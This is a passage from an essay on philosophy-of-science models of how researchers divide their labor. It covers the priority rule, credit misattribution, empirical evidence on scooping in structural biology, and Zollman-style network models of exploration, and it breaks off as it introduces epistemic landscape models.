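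Under the priority rule, as Michael Strevens defines it, scientists earn rewards only for what they achieve, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement (quoted in Rubin and Schneider, *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, 2021). A team can therefore work for years, make a real discovery and get nothing because another team was a week faster. Although this looks wasteful and rather cruel, Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the rule on the grounds that it divides resources among research programs in the way that most benefits society.

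Rewarding effort or talent would give scientists no reason to prefer a promising program to a hopeless one. Rewarding achievement gives them a reason to, and it also spreads them out, because the members of a successful program have to share its credit. But a community could reward achievement without the priority rule, which gives all the credit to whoever succeeds first. Romero (2017) reports in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that Strevens compares this rule with a scheme that rewards every program in line with its expected usefulness. Scientists would spread out under either, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger program, and Strevens thinks it is more efficient for that reason.

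To see why it has this effect, let s₁ and s₂ be the chances that the favorite and the rival succeed with their present members. Suppose that they succeed independently, and that if both succeed the favorite is first with probability w₁. If every success earns credit, the favorite earns it with probability s₁. If only the first success does, that probability falls to

s₁(1 − s₂) + s₁s₂w₁

(Rubin and Schneider print this as s₁ + s₁s₂w₁, which counts twice the cases where both succeed.) If each program is equally likely to be first, each loses s₁s₂/2, but this loss matters more to the weaker program. At the 72/28 split, it removes 11 percent of the favorite's chance of earning credit and 29 percent of the rival's, so researchers leave the rival.

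Whether their leaving helps the community depends on how many people were already on the favorite, which in turn depends on how a program's members share credit. Strevens assumes that a successful program receives a fixed amount of prestige, which its members divide according to their contributions. If the members are interchangeable, this could mean equal shares, as in Kitcher's lottery. Each person's credit could instead match what she adds to her program's chance of winning. The table shows the resulting splits for the 100 researchers when the programs succeed independently and are equally likely to be first.

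| Arrangement | Split (favorite/rival) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, every success rewarded | 72/28 | 0.678 |
| Equal shares, only the first rewarded | 80/20 | 0.667 |
| Credit for what each person adds, every success rewarded | 57/43 | 0.681 |
| Credit for what each person adds, only the first rewarded | 59/41 | 0.681 |
| Planner's best split | 63/37 | 0.682 |
| Everyone on the favorite | 100/0 | 0.596 |

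The priority rule draws more people to the favorite. This makes the split worse when colleagues share credit equally, because the favorite already has too many people, but partly corrects it when credit matches what each person adds, because the favorite then has too few. Strevens's case for winner-take-all credit is therefore stronger in fields where people can tell who contributed what. Still, all four credit schemes come within two percentage points of the best split, so in this example choosing among them matters much less than having one at all.

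Strevens's defense applies to races in which, as Romero quotes him, "the second discovery brings nothing at all". That may be true of a second proof of a theorem, but a second vaccine might work for people whom the first doesn't protect. A community that rewarded only the first vaccine would then put too little effort into the second. Strevens also thinks the rule is fair, since society generally rewards people in proportion to the benefits they provide. Both arguments hold only if credit goes to the people who earned it.

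### Limited knowledge and misplaced credit

Weisberg objects that the models of Kitcher and Strevens require every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing. Kitcher accepts that the scientists in his model know more than real ones could, but he compares this to the way philosophers standardly idealize scientists' rough judgments about which theory has better support by giving them exact probabilities. He argues that scientists do have a rough sense that too many people are using a method, or that a method has little hope without a critical mass.

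That reply works if scientists' rough judgments are right on average. In the example, though, limited knowledge biases them all in the same direction. Suppose that everyone is on the favorite and each researcher knows of only ten colleagues, whom she takes to be the whole field. She thinks her chance of the prize is 2.3 percent, but it is really 0.6 percent. Moving to the rival would give her only 1.5 percent, so she stays, and so does everyone else. Moving would look worthwhile only if she knew of at least 33 colleagues. Muldoon and Weisberg simulate scientists who know only part of what others are doing. Rubin and Schneider conclude from that work that when scientists differ from one another and know little about what others are doing, the community can end up far from the pattern Strevens describes.

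Kitcher also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone shares the same standard of merit. If each method instead had its own audience with its own prize, and the favorite's prize were worth twice as much, researchers would divide between fast-responding methods in proportion to each method's ceiling times the value of its prize. The split would move from 67/33 to 80/20, although neither method's chances had changed. A field whose audiences disagree about which results are important may therefore divide its researchers according to the size of those audiences.

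Rubin and Schneider question the assumption that the community gives credit to the winner. In their view, individual scientists credit whomever they hear about first, and prestige follows once most of them have heard the same name. One of their examples is the "Schelling model" of how neighborhoods become segregated. James Sakoda published a more general version before Thomas Schelling published his, but Schelling's popular book made the idea known. In quantum mechanics, Grete Hermann found a flaw in 1935 in a famous proof by John von Neumann. She was ignored, and John Bell got the credit when he found the flaw again in 1964.

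Their simulation has 100 scientists in a network, where each newcomer links to four others and prefers people who already have many links. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. The rest learn of it one by one, each from the nearest person who already has an opinion, and a scientist wins the prestige if two-thirds of the community credit her. The oldest members win most often because they have the most links. Everyone is equally good at research, but when one social group has historically dominated the field, its members win 42 percent of contests against members of the other group, lose 17 percent, and tie the rest. If the other group is a small minority and people strongly prefer to link to their own kind, this gap can persist even after the minority has reached its proportional share of the field.

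Rubin and Schneider then let new scientists choose between two programs, taking into account how often people like them have recently received credit in each. The community starts at the best split, 70/30, and quickly departs from it. This undermines the claim that the priority rule steers people accurately, but the departure may do little harm. Rubin and Schneider measure it by the number of people in the wrong program, and in their example that number barely affects the chance of success, which is 0.92 at the best split and would still be 0.91 with 30 people in the wrong program. Their evidence that the rule is unfair is stronger than their evidence that it leads to a harmful division of labor.

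### Competitors who choose similar projects

In the models discussed so far, scientists choose between existing programs. Real teams also decide how much their work should differ from everyone else's. Dasgupta and Maskin modeled this choice by placing projects along a line, with the most promising in the middle, and concluded that credit gives teams too little reason to differ.

This is because when both teams succeed, the second success is worth nothing to society, but each team still expects to win the prize half the time. A team's expected prize is therefore its chance of success minus only half the chance that both succeed. If it moves away from its competitor, society gets the full benefit of the reduced overlap, while the team gets half.

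If moving away from the middle would lower a team's own chance of success by 1 percentage point and the chance that both teams succeed by 1.5 points, the chance that at least one team succeeds would rise by half a point. Society would benefit, but the team would not. Its expected credit would fall by 1 point because of its own lower chance of success and recover only 0.75 points because a double success is less likely, so it stays near the middle.

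This is consistent with Kitcher's model, where prize-seekers also crowd too much in many cases. But it is a more serious problem for a field that is still working out what its options are. If scientists choose between two fixed programs, anyone who leaves the favorite is doing something different. When the options aren't fixed, a team can leave the most crowded project for one that is only slightly different, and the community may count ten projects that would all fail for the same reason.

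### What being scooped costs

All of these models depend on how much more credit the winner gets than the runner-up. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing, structural biologists must upload their structures to a database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps them hidden until around the date of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had finished the same structure before either knew about the other. They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

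Scientists who lost a race received less credit than the winners, but far more than they would in a winner-take-all system. Journals were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish the losing project. The losing paper was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations, which left it with 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. Losing also reduced citations to scientists' later work, by 20 percent overall and by 34 percent for novices.

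Put into the independent-success example with equal shares, a runner-up who keeps 79 percent of the winner's credit produces a split of about 74/26. This is much closer to the 72/28 of a community that rewards every success than to the 80/20 of strict winner-take-all. (The calculation assumes that a team without a competitor earns as much credit as the winner of a race.)

However, scientists act on their beliefs, and they overestimate how bad losing is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the data. They also expected a loser to receive 59 percent fewer citations. Even believing in a penalty that large would move the split in the example only to about 76/24, so a mistaken fear of losing probably does more to make scientists hurry than to change which program they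 join.

Reputation also affected the division of credit. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46 percent, less than the losing team. This fits Rubin and Schneider's view that credit depends partly on who is already prominent.

The main estimates cover teams that had finished their work before they lost the race. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that lost after their first experiments but before uploading a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost later, and used the time to add structures or to study what the protein does. Some of the effort that a race seems to waste therefore goes into different work. It is less clear how far these findings apply to other fields. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it may add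 less than a second paper on an open-ended question. In pure mathematics, a second proof may earn even less credit, because nobody needs a replication.

### Speed against quality

Kitcher and Strevens treat a discovery as something a program either makes or doesn't. In practice, scientists also decide how carefully to work, and a race gives them a reason to stop early. The economists Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) that this does the most damage to research on the most important problems. A project that promises more acclaim attracts more competitors, and each of them has to publish sooner to avoid losing.

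They tested this with the same database, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They used each protein's known characteristics to predict how many citations its structure would receive, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race (roughly 10 percent were, compared with 6 percent of the low-potential ones). Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

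Controlling for the size of the molecule, since important proteins might be harder to work on, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also found a weaker link between potential and low quality among publicly funded groups that had less reason to race. These groups had the task of mapping a wide variety of proteins and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment across several sciences, researchers led to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results are good evidence that racing itself lowers quality.

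Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these experiments, at $120,000 a structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the database opened in 1971. A planner who counted only discoveries would miss this cost, because a hurried structure and a careful one both count as successes.

The same pressure can make results less reliable in fields that depend on statistics. In a 2021 model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, researchers choose their sample size. According to Hill and Stein's summary, larger samples take longer, so more competition leads to smaller samples and less trustworthy findings. Tiokhin accepts that rewarding priority has benefits, but told ASU News that it may tempt scientists to cut corners (*How evolution can change science for the better*, 2021).

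Romero objects that Strevens's defense requires the first discovery to contribute everything, while a finding that others can't reproduce contributes very little. Reviewers check a paper's methods but don't repeat its experiments, so a scientist can win credit for a published result before anyone knows whether it holds up. Romero cites an attempt to repeat published psychology experiments, which replicated about 39 percent of the findings. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11 percent. The studies that failed had received about as many citations as those that held up.

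The priority rule also discourages people from finding this out, since someone who confirms a result comes second. Romero reports that direct replications make up less than 1 percent of publications in the social sciences. In 2011, for example, a leading psychology journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people remembering words better because they would practice them later. Other researchers failed to reproduce the effect in three laboratories, and the same journal rejected their paper because it did not accept replications. A planner would assign some people to checking results, but very few scientists competing for credit choose that work, even when they spread themselves across many rival programs.

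The priority rule may also discourage rival programs from cooperating. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), Strevens notes that such programs would reach their common goal sooner if they shared information, but that the rule gives each a strong reason not to. He argues that scientists should be willing to sign a social contract that requires sharing, although each would still be tempted to break it. Remco Heesen disagrees in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, using a game-theoretic model to show that scientists who want credit can have reason to share even if nobody enforces sharing. Structural biologists, however, seem to withhold their findings. Four in five of those Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication.

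### How much of the argument survives

Kitcher's modest claim holds up well. Researchers who want credit will divide their effort better than if they all joined the most promising program, provided that a few people can make progress on a neglected program and others can see that it is neglected. In the examples with diminishing returns and k = 0.05, they come within a few percentage points of the best split under every credit scheme considered. None of the objections removes most of their advantage over everyone joining the same program unless researchers know very little about what others are doing.

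Strevens's stronger claim, that the priority rule in particular leads to a roughly optimal division of labor, is harder to defend. In the examples, the rule does only slightly better or worse than other credit schemes, and data from structural biology suggest that real credit is not close to winner-take-all. The rule's harms, hurried work and missing replications, are also better documented than its benefits for the division of labor.

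Credit is least useful for a program that needs a critical mass it doesn't have, because no individual gains by joining alone. It also works poorly where a community can't easily tell a real discovery from an apparent one. Kitcher's chemists compete to find a molecular structure that everyone will recognize as correct. If they competed to persuade a committee instead, they would divide among methods according to each one's chance of persuading it, and the most persuasive method might not be the one most likely to find the structure.

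## How sharing results can end a search too early

The models of Kitcher and Strevens treat each program's prospects as known. In practice, researchers learn about them from their own and other people's results, and what they learn decides what they work on next. The social contract that Strevens proposes would oblige them to share those results as widely as possible. But in one well-known family of models, a community that shares everything is more likely to abandon the better of two approaches than a community whose members know less.

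### The two-armed bandit

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but can only find out which one that is by playing. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal studied groups of people who face such a choice and can see some of each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied their model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

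Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. The old drug works half the time, and everyone knows this. The new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable she thinks it is that the new drug is better. Every round then has three steps:

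1. Doctors with a credence above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients each. The others prescribe the old drug.
2. Each doctor sees her own results and those of her neighbors in the network.
3. She updates her credence on all these results by Bayes' rule.

The third step is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that the new drug is better divided by the probability that it is worse. If k of 1,000 patients recover on the new drug, the doctor multiplies her odds by

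(0.501/0.499)^(2k − 1000)

A doctor with a credence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. If she sees one batch with 480 recoveries, her odds fall to 1.28 and her credence to 0.56, so she continues with the new drug. If she sees three such batches at once, her odds fall to 0.93 and her credence to 0.48, and she goes back to the old one. About one in ten batches has 480 recoveries or fewer, even when the true success rate is 50.1 percent.

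Once she switches to the old drug, she stops producing evidence about which drug is better, because everyone already knows how well the old one works. If every doctor's credence drops below 0.5, nobody tests the new drug, so no further evidence arrives and the community keeps using the worse drug permanently.

Zollman illustrates this with four researchers whose credences in a new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results. Each such result has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so both researchers will get one 16 percent of the time. After they share these results, the four credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and no one tests the treatment any further. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result,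 her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

Isolation doesn't protect an individual for long, though. Imagine a doctor working alone who has a credence of 0.6 that each of 1,000 new drugs is better than the old one. Suppose her credences are accurate, so that 600 of the drugs are better and 400 are worse. With enough testing, she will abandon all 400 of the worse ones. But she abandons a drug when her credence in it falls to 0.5, and half of the drugs at that point are better than the old one. She therefore also abandons about 400 of the better drugs, or nearer 370 because the last batch of results usually takes her credence a little below 0.5. Even though she reasons correctly throughout, she loses about six in ten of the drugs she should have kept. A community can do better only if someone else is still testing a drug when she gives up, and she hears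 about it.

### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Bala and Goyal had already found that if people stand in an endless line and each sees only the two people beside her, the group is certain to settle on the better action, given some mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. But if a small "royal family" whom everyone can see joins the line, the group may settle on the worse action, because a run of bad luck in the royal family misleads everybody at once.

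To test whether this also happens in groups of realistic size, Zollman simulated three kinds of network, with 10,000 runs for each size. In a cycle, everyone sits in a ring and sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle found the better action most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

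He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the chance of success was between 80 and 90 percent, and the best predictor of success among the standard measures was the share of possible links that a network contained. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The fastest networks were complete or nearly so. A small gain in accuracy sometimes came with a large increase in the time to reach agreement.

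The sparse network was more accurate because unlucky results reached fewer people. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed their action in a complete six-person network as in the most accurate one. When only one person was still testing the new action, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In the sparse network, people who had not seen the bad results kept testing the new action, and their later successes could persuade their neighbors to resume.

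This depends on results eventually reaching everyone. If the doctors never communicated, those who started with a credence below 0.5 would never try the new drug, and many of the others would give it up. Only about a third would end up prescribing the better drug. Zollman therefore recommends limiting information only in ways that keep the network connected.

Zollman presents this as an alternative to Kitcher's solution, in which some scientists pursue a theory they think inferior for the sake of credit. Zollman's scientists always work on whatever they think best, and they remain divided because they have seen different evidence. The benefit is narrower, however, because every network eventually abandons a new action that is worse, and a sparse network only takes longer to do so. In a field where most new ideas are bad, slow communication would delay the evaluation of all of them and improve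 accuracy on only a few.

### Stubbornness as a substitute for isolation

In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let researchers consider every possible success rate instead of only two. Each researcher's initial opinion of a drug works like a record of imaginary past trials, and a longer record makes the researcher more stubborn. If two researchers both start with an estimate of 50 percent, one based on 2 successes in 4 imaginary trials and the other on 3,500 in 7,000, and both then see 480 recoveries in 1,000 new trials, the first lowers the estimate to 48.0 percent and the second to 49.75 percent.

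When researchers had weak initial opinions, the cycle again did best. When their opinions were very strong, the order of the networks reversed, with the complete network doing best. Stubborn researchers don't abandon an option after a few bad batches of results, however many colleagues they hear from, so they don't need isolation to keep them from giving up too early. But they need a great deal of evidence to change their minds when they are wrong, and they get it fastest in a complete network.

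Combining stubbornness with isolation was harmful. As Wu and O'Connor (2022) explain in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, the community then learns so slowly that it looks as if it will never agree. Zollman stopped each run after 10,000 rounds and counted any group that still disagreed as a failure. Some of those groups might have reached the right answer eventually, but each member had already run ten million trials by the cutoff.

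Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it explores several approaches at once before settling on one. If the period is too short, the community may drop the better approach because of bad luck. If it is too long, some researchers go on using the worse approach after the evidence could have settled the matter. Isolation and stubbornness both lengthen the period, so a community that already has plenty of one should not add the other.

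### The stomach-ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them mainly on stomach acid, although some researchers had suspected bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that one of these, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. On Zollman's account, Palmer's study was too influential. If fewer researchers had read it or believed it, some of them might have continued to look for bacteria, and patients might have had a cure decades earlier.

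The story is probably wrong, though it fits the model well. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether anyone was still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. The letters "acid" appear in 145 of them. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail. Research on the hypothesis had almost disappeared before Palmer began, so he could hardly have ended it.

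A wider search by Radomski and colleagues supports this. In the medical database PubMed, 10 of 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 matched a search for bacteria, and most of the 10 had nothing to do with the bacterial hypothesis. In the next eleven years, 13 of 3,251 matched. The share is 0.4 percent in both periods, so there is no sign of a drop after 1954.

The bacterial hypothesis had lost support for several other reasons. One prominent advocate, Edward Rosenow, blamed bacteria that spread from the teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. Surgeons found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. During the Second World War ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress. By then many researchers also thought that several causes acted together, so they were no longer choosing between two theories.

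Radomski and colleagues searched only English-language papers in one database, so they might have missed bacterial research published elsewhere. Even so, blaming Palmer now requires identifying researchers he discouraged.

They also doubt that there is a better example of a community that pursued the superior hypothesis and then dropped it mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They can name few superior theories that a whole field rejected or ignored, and the other well-known ones, Mendel's genetics and continental drift, don't seem to fit the pattern. Usually some researchers keep defending the theory, and a controversy follows. Sharing a flawed study widely also means that more people might notice the error.

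The last point is a fair criticism of the model, in which nobody examines how a colleague obtained her results. The shortage of examples is weaker evidence. We know about continental drift and *Helicobacter* because scientists eventually came back to them. The model predicts that a field can drop the better theory and never return to it, and historians would then have no reason to call this a mistake. For now, the historical record neither confirms the danger nor rules it out. Šešelja's *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling* treats Zollman's model as a proof that such an outcome is possible, which is a reasonable description of what it shows.

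### When the effect disappears

Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever the difference between the two actions. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range, varying the better action's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7 and the group size from 4 to 100 people. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. They call the cycle's advantage in accuracy over the complete network the Zollman effect.

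With ten people and batches of 1,000 trials, the effect was less than 2 percentage points when the better action succeeded 51 percent of the time, and zero when it succeeded 52.5 percent of the time or more. The effect was larger with smaller batches or smaller groups. It never reversed, but it was undetectable over most of the range.

A sparse network can take much longer to reach agreement. With 100 people and the original success rate of 50.1 percent, the complete network found the better action in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in 100 percent. The complete network took 20 rounds on average to reach agreement, and the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, a community using the cycle would wait about 165 years instead of 20 months to raise its chance of finding the better action by less than one percentage point.

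Both patterns make sense given how far a single round moves opinions. At a success rate of 50.1 percent, a typical batch, with 501 recoveries, raises a doctor's credence from 0.6 to only 0.602, so opinions drift for a long time and there are many chances for bad luck to end the search. If the two possible rates are instead 51 and 49 percent, a typical batch, with 510 recoveries, raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.77, and ten such batches make her almost certain.

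In a complete network, the accuracy of large groups probably depends more on the range of initial opinions than on the amount of data their members collect, which is the explanation Rosenstock and colleagues give. Everyone sees the same evidence, so the doctor who starts out most confident is always the last to give up, and the community fails only if she does. When N doctors have starting credences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each round moves opinions only slightly, the reasoning about the 1,000 drugs gives an average chance of failure of about 1/(N − 1). This is 11 percent for ten doctors and 1 percent for 100, close to the 0.88 percent in the simulation. If all 100 doctors had started at 0.6, they would have had a 17 percent chance of giving up in the first round, despite having results from 100,000 patients.

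The model also assumes that work on the old option reveals nothing about the new one. Wu and O'Connor point out that scientific theories are often related, so a test of one also provides evidence about the other. In the extreme case, a single experiment decides between them. The danger of ending the search too early is greatest where each approach has its own methods and only its supporters produce evidence about it.

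### Caution and deliberate exploration

Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to recommend less communication exactly when good data are scarce. A community can share all its results and still avoid ending its search too early if its members don't drop an approach as soon as it falls slightly behind. The philosophers Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja rebuilt Zollman's 2010 model, changing how the simulated researchers assess theories, among other things. They conclude in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

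Doctors can greatly reduce the risk of abandoning a better drug by waiting for stronger evidence before they switch. Suppose ten doctors in a complete network keep testing the new drug until their credence falls to 0.1 instead of 0.5. By the same reasoning as before, their chance of abandoning a better drug falls from about 11 percent to about 1 percent, with no restriction on what anyone reads. If the drug is really worse, they run about 275 more batches before giving up. At a difference of one recovery per thousand patients, about 275 fewer people recover among the 275,000 patients in those batches.

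A researcher can keep testing a chemical theory she doubts with a clear conscience, but a doctor who shows this kind of caution would be giving patients a drug she thinks is probably worse. Wu and O'Connor note that research ethics generally allows a trial only while there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. Different doctors can each test the treatment they favor when experts disagree, but once nearly everyone has lost faith in a treatment, testing it further may be unethical even if it would be informative.

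Researchers can also explore at random, as Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman study in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016). In the model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, eight researchers choose between a safe action that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Each usually takes the action with the better record so far but sometimes tries the other at random. Researchers in the cycle get higher returns than those in the complete network when such exploration is rare, and lower returns when it is common. In the runs by Rosenstock and colleagues, a 5 percent rate of exploration favored the cycle and a 35 percent rate favored the complete network. Both differences shrank as the risky action became more obviously better.

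A community can therefore have both diversity and open communication if its members explore enough. But each of them would prefer someone else to do the exploring. Suppose that trying the unpopular option sets a researcher back 1 unit of progress on her own work, and that the resulting information is worth 0.5 units to each of the eight people in her group, herself included. The group gains 4 units and loses 1, but she loses half a unit overall, so she waits for a colleague to try it. Her colleagues reason the same way. Better communication doesn't remove the temptation to wait and may well increase it, because people can learn from an experiment without running it.

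People whose involvement is short can explore too little even when each of them has future decisions to improve, as Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. In their model, agents such as shoppers or users of AI systems arrive one after another, see the complete record of everyone before them, and make a fixed number of choices before leaving. An agent may experiment early in her stay in order to choose better later. Even so, there is always some chance that the agents will only ever try the better option a limited number of times, and the resulting losses grow in proportion to time. The result holds for any fixed length of stay, and whether agents care about their total reward, their best result or their worst.

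By contrast, earlier work on people who stay forever found that they learn which option is better but still explore too little because they rely on one another. Researchers are somewhere in between. A doctoral student with three years of funding has much less reason to test an unpopular approach than someone with a permanent post, even if both read the same papers and want the same things.

### Which mechanisms a community could use

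Wu and O'Connor review the mechanisms that prolong exploration in these models and ask which of them a real community should adopt. Some are plainly undesirable. In one model, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalized group, while the marginalized group uses everyone's results. The dominant group has less data, so it spends longer testing different options. The marginalized group learns from those tests and more often reaches the truth. In another model, company researchers read academic work but keep their own results secret. The academics take longer to settle on an answer, and the companies benefit from the extra exploration.

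| Mechanism | Wu and O'Connor's assessment |
|---|---|
| Limiting communication | Generally not worth it: slow, hard to enforce and contrary to the norm that scientists share their results |
| Stubbornness and mild confirmation bias | May help, but too risky to encourage; in larger amounts they leave the community permanently divided |
| Distrust between social groups | Not worth encouraging, but a demographically mixed community may benefit where some distrust already exists |
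| Ignoring marginalized colleagues | Unjust; communities should promote these colleagues' work |
| Company secrecy | Require companies to share their results, perhaps after a delay |
| Exploration supported by funders | Promising, because it comes closest to what decision theory recommends |

Most of these judgments are convincing, but the one on company secrecy is harder to reconcile with the models. If companies had to share results immediately, academics would have more data and would settle sooner, which puts accuracy at risk. A delay reduces this problem, because academics explore while the results are still secret and learn from them afterward. The strongest reason for requiring disclosure is probably that companies should not be the only ones to profit from public research.

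Wu and O'Connor advise against limiting communication, with one exception. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope's first picture of a black hole each developed a method and produced an image before comparing results. Because the teams had worked separately, the images were unlikely to be similar just because one team had copied another's mistake. This isolation was temporary and served to check one result. In Zollman's sparse networks, researchers go without relevant data for as long as the dispute lasts, so that some of them keep working on rival theories.

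### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that less communication can help, mostly on problems more complicated than a choice between two options. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone in which participants searched for solutions with high payoffs. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult.

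Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a clearer result in 2016. As Wu and O'Connor describe the experiment, teams of six tried to develop better technologies, and each advance built on earlier ones. Teams that explored too little at the start were at a disadvantage, because their early choices closed off later possibilities. Teams in which all six members saw every innovation never discovered the most advanced technologies. Partly connected teams were much more likely to discover them, because small groups followed different paths and then combined what they had found. This resembles a field in which two approaches turn out to be complementary. The benefit differs from the one in Zollman's model, where one option is better and the community needs to find out which.

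Other experiments have studied judgments rather than searches. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson had people revise their answers after seeing other people's. Individual and collective errors were smaller in a network of mostly local links than when everyone saw everyone else's answers.

Zollman also describes a long series of experiments on information cascades, in which people see each other's conclusions but not the evidence for them. Each participant privately draws a few marbles from a bag and then announces whether she thinks it holds more red or more blue ones. If the first three people say "red" and the fourth has drawn two blue marbles and one red, she should still say "red", because the first announcement alone is stronger evidence than her own draw. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the announcements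 stop adding information and the whole group may be wrong. Real groups fail to use all their information, much as the theory predicts. They sometimes do better than it predicts because a participant trusts her own marbles over the announcements and later participants learn from her.

Cascades and bandit problems can both leave a group settled on the wrong option, but they call for opposite remedies. The cascade would not occur if participants shared more, by showing their marbles instead of announcing a color. Zollman's doctors already share all their data, and sharing less could help them because the trouble starts when the shared results lead everyone to stop collecting more.

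The experimental evidence is less uniform than Zollman's summary suggests. He lists a 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but Wu and O'Connor report that it found poorly connected groups were generally at a disadvantage in solving problems. None of the groups in these experiments worked for years on one question or competed for grants, so the results show how people share and copy solutions over a short period, which is only part of what a research community does.

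### What holds across models

Zollman's review finds no general answer to whether more connections are good for a community. In models where people only average each other's opinions, a complete network does as well as any. Fewer links can help when people have to look for evidence, because the group's opinion can then stop it from gathering more information. In information cascades, seeing other people's choices can make the group less accurate, and when a false idea is spreading, the best network is one that slows it down. Even in searches for evidence, Rosenstock and colleagues note that well-connected networks do better when biased researchers are trying to sway the community.

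The benefit of transient diversity is a more robust result. It appears in bandit models and in models where researchers search among hundreds of possible approaches, provided the problem is hard. On easy problems, individuals find the answer by themselves and diversity adds little. The mechanisms that preserve diversity also generally delay agreement. A community that faces a hard problem therefore has good reason to keep several approaches going, but much less reason to restrict communication to do so.

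*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion by asking a different question, which is whether a scientist should become less confident when an equally competent colleague disagrees with her. Earlier simulations suggested that giving way like this slows a community down. In the paper's bandit model, researchers share their opinions as well as their data. If they each test only the theory they think most likely to succeed, groups do better when members stick to their own views. If they also explore other theories, giving way does no harm. So what researchers test matters as well as what they believe, and a funder can influence what they test without trying to control their beliefs.

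## How scientists explore approaches of unknown value

The doctors in the bandit models know they have two drugs to choose from, and Kitcher's chemists know they have two methods. Researchers often have no such list. They have a topic and a great many possible ways of studying it, and they find out what an approach is worth only by trying it or hearing from someone who has.

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a model for this situation, which they think is more common than a race to a single answer. In one of their examples, from synthetic biology, a group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, a second group put these into a strand of DNA, and a third used computers to study how stable the new molecules were. Each group built on the others' work, and no group's success closed the topic the way Watson and Crick's ended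 the search for the structure of DNA.

### Controls, followers and mavericks

Each point in an epistemic landscape is a research approach, a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches lie close together. The height of a point is the significance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach, and nobody knows the height in advance.

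Weisberg and Muldoon used a grid of 101 by 101 squares, which makes 10,201 approaches. The edges wrap around, so a scientist who walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two smooth hills, one slightly higher than the other. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and follow one of three rules:

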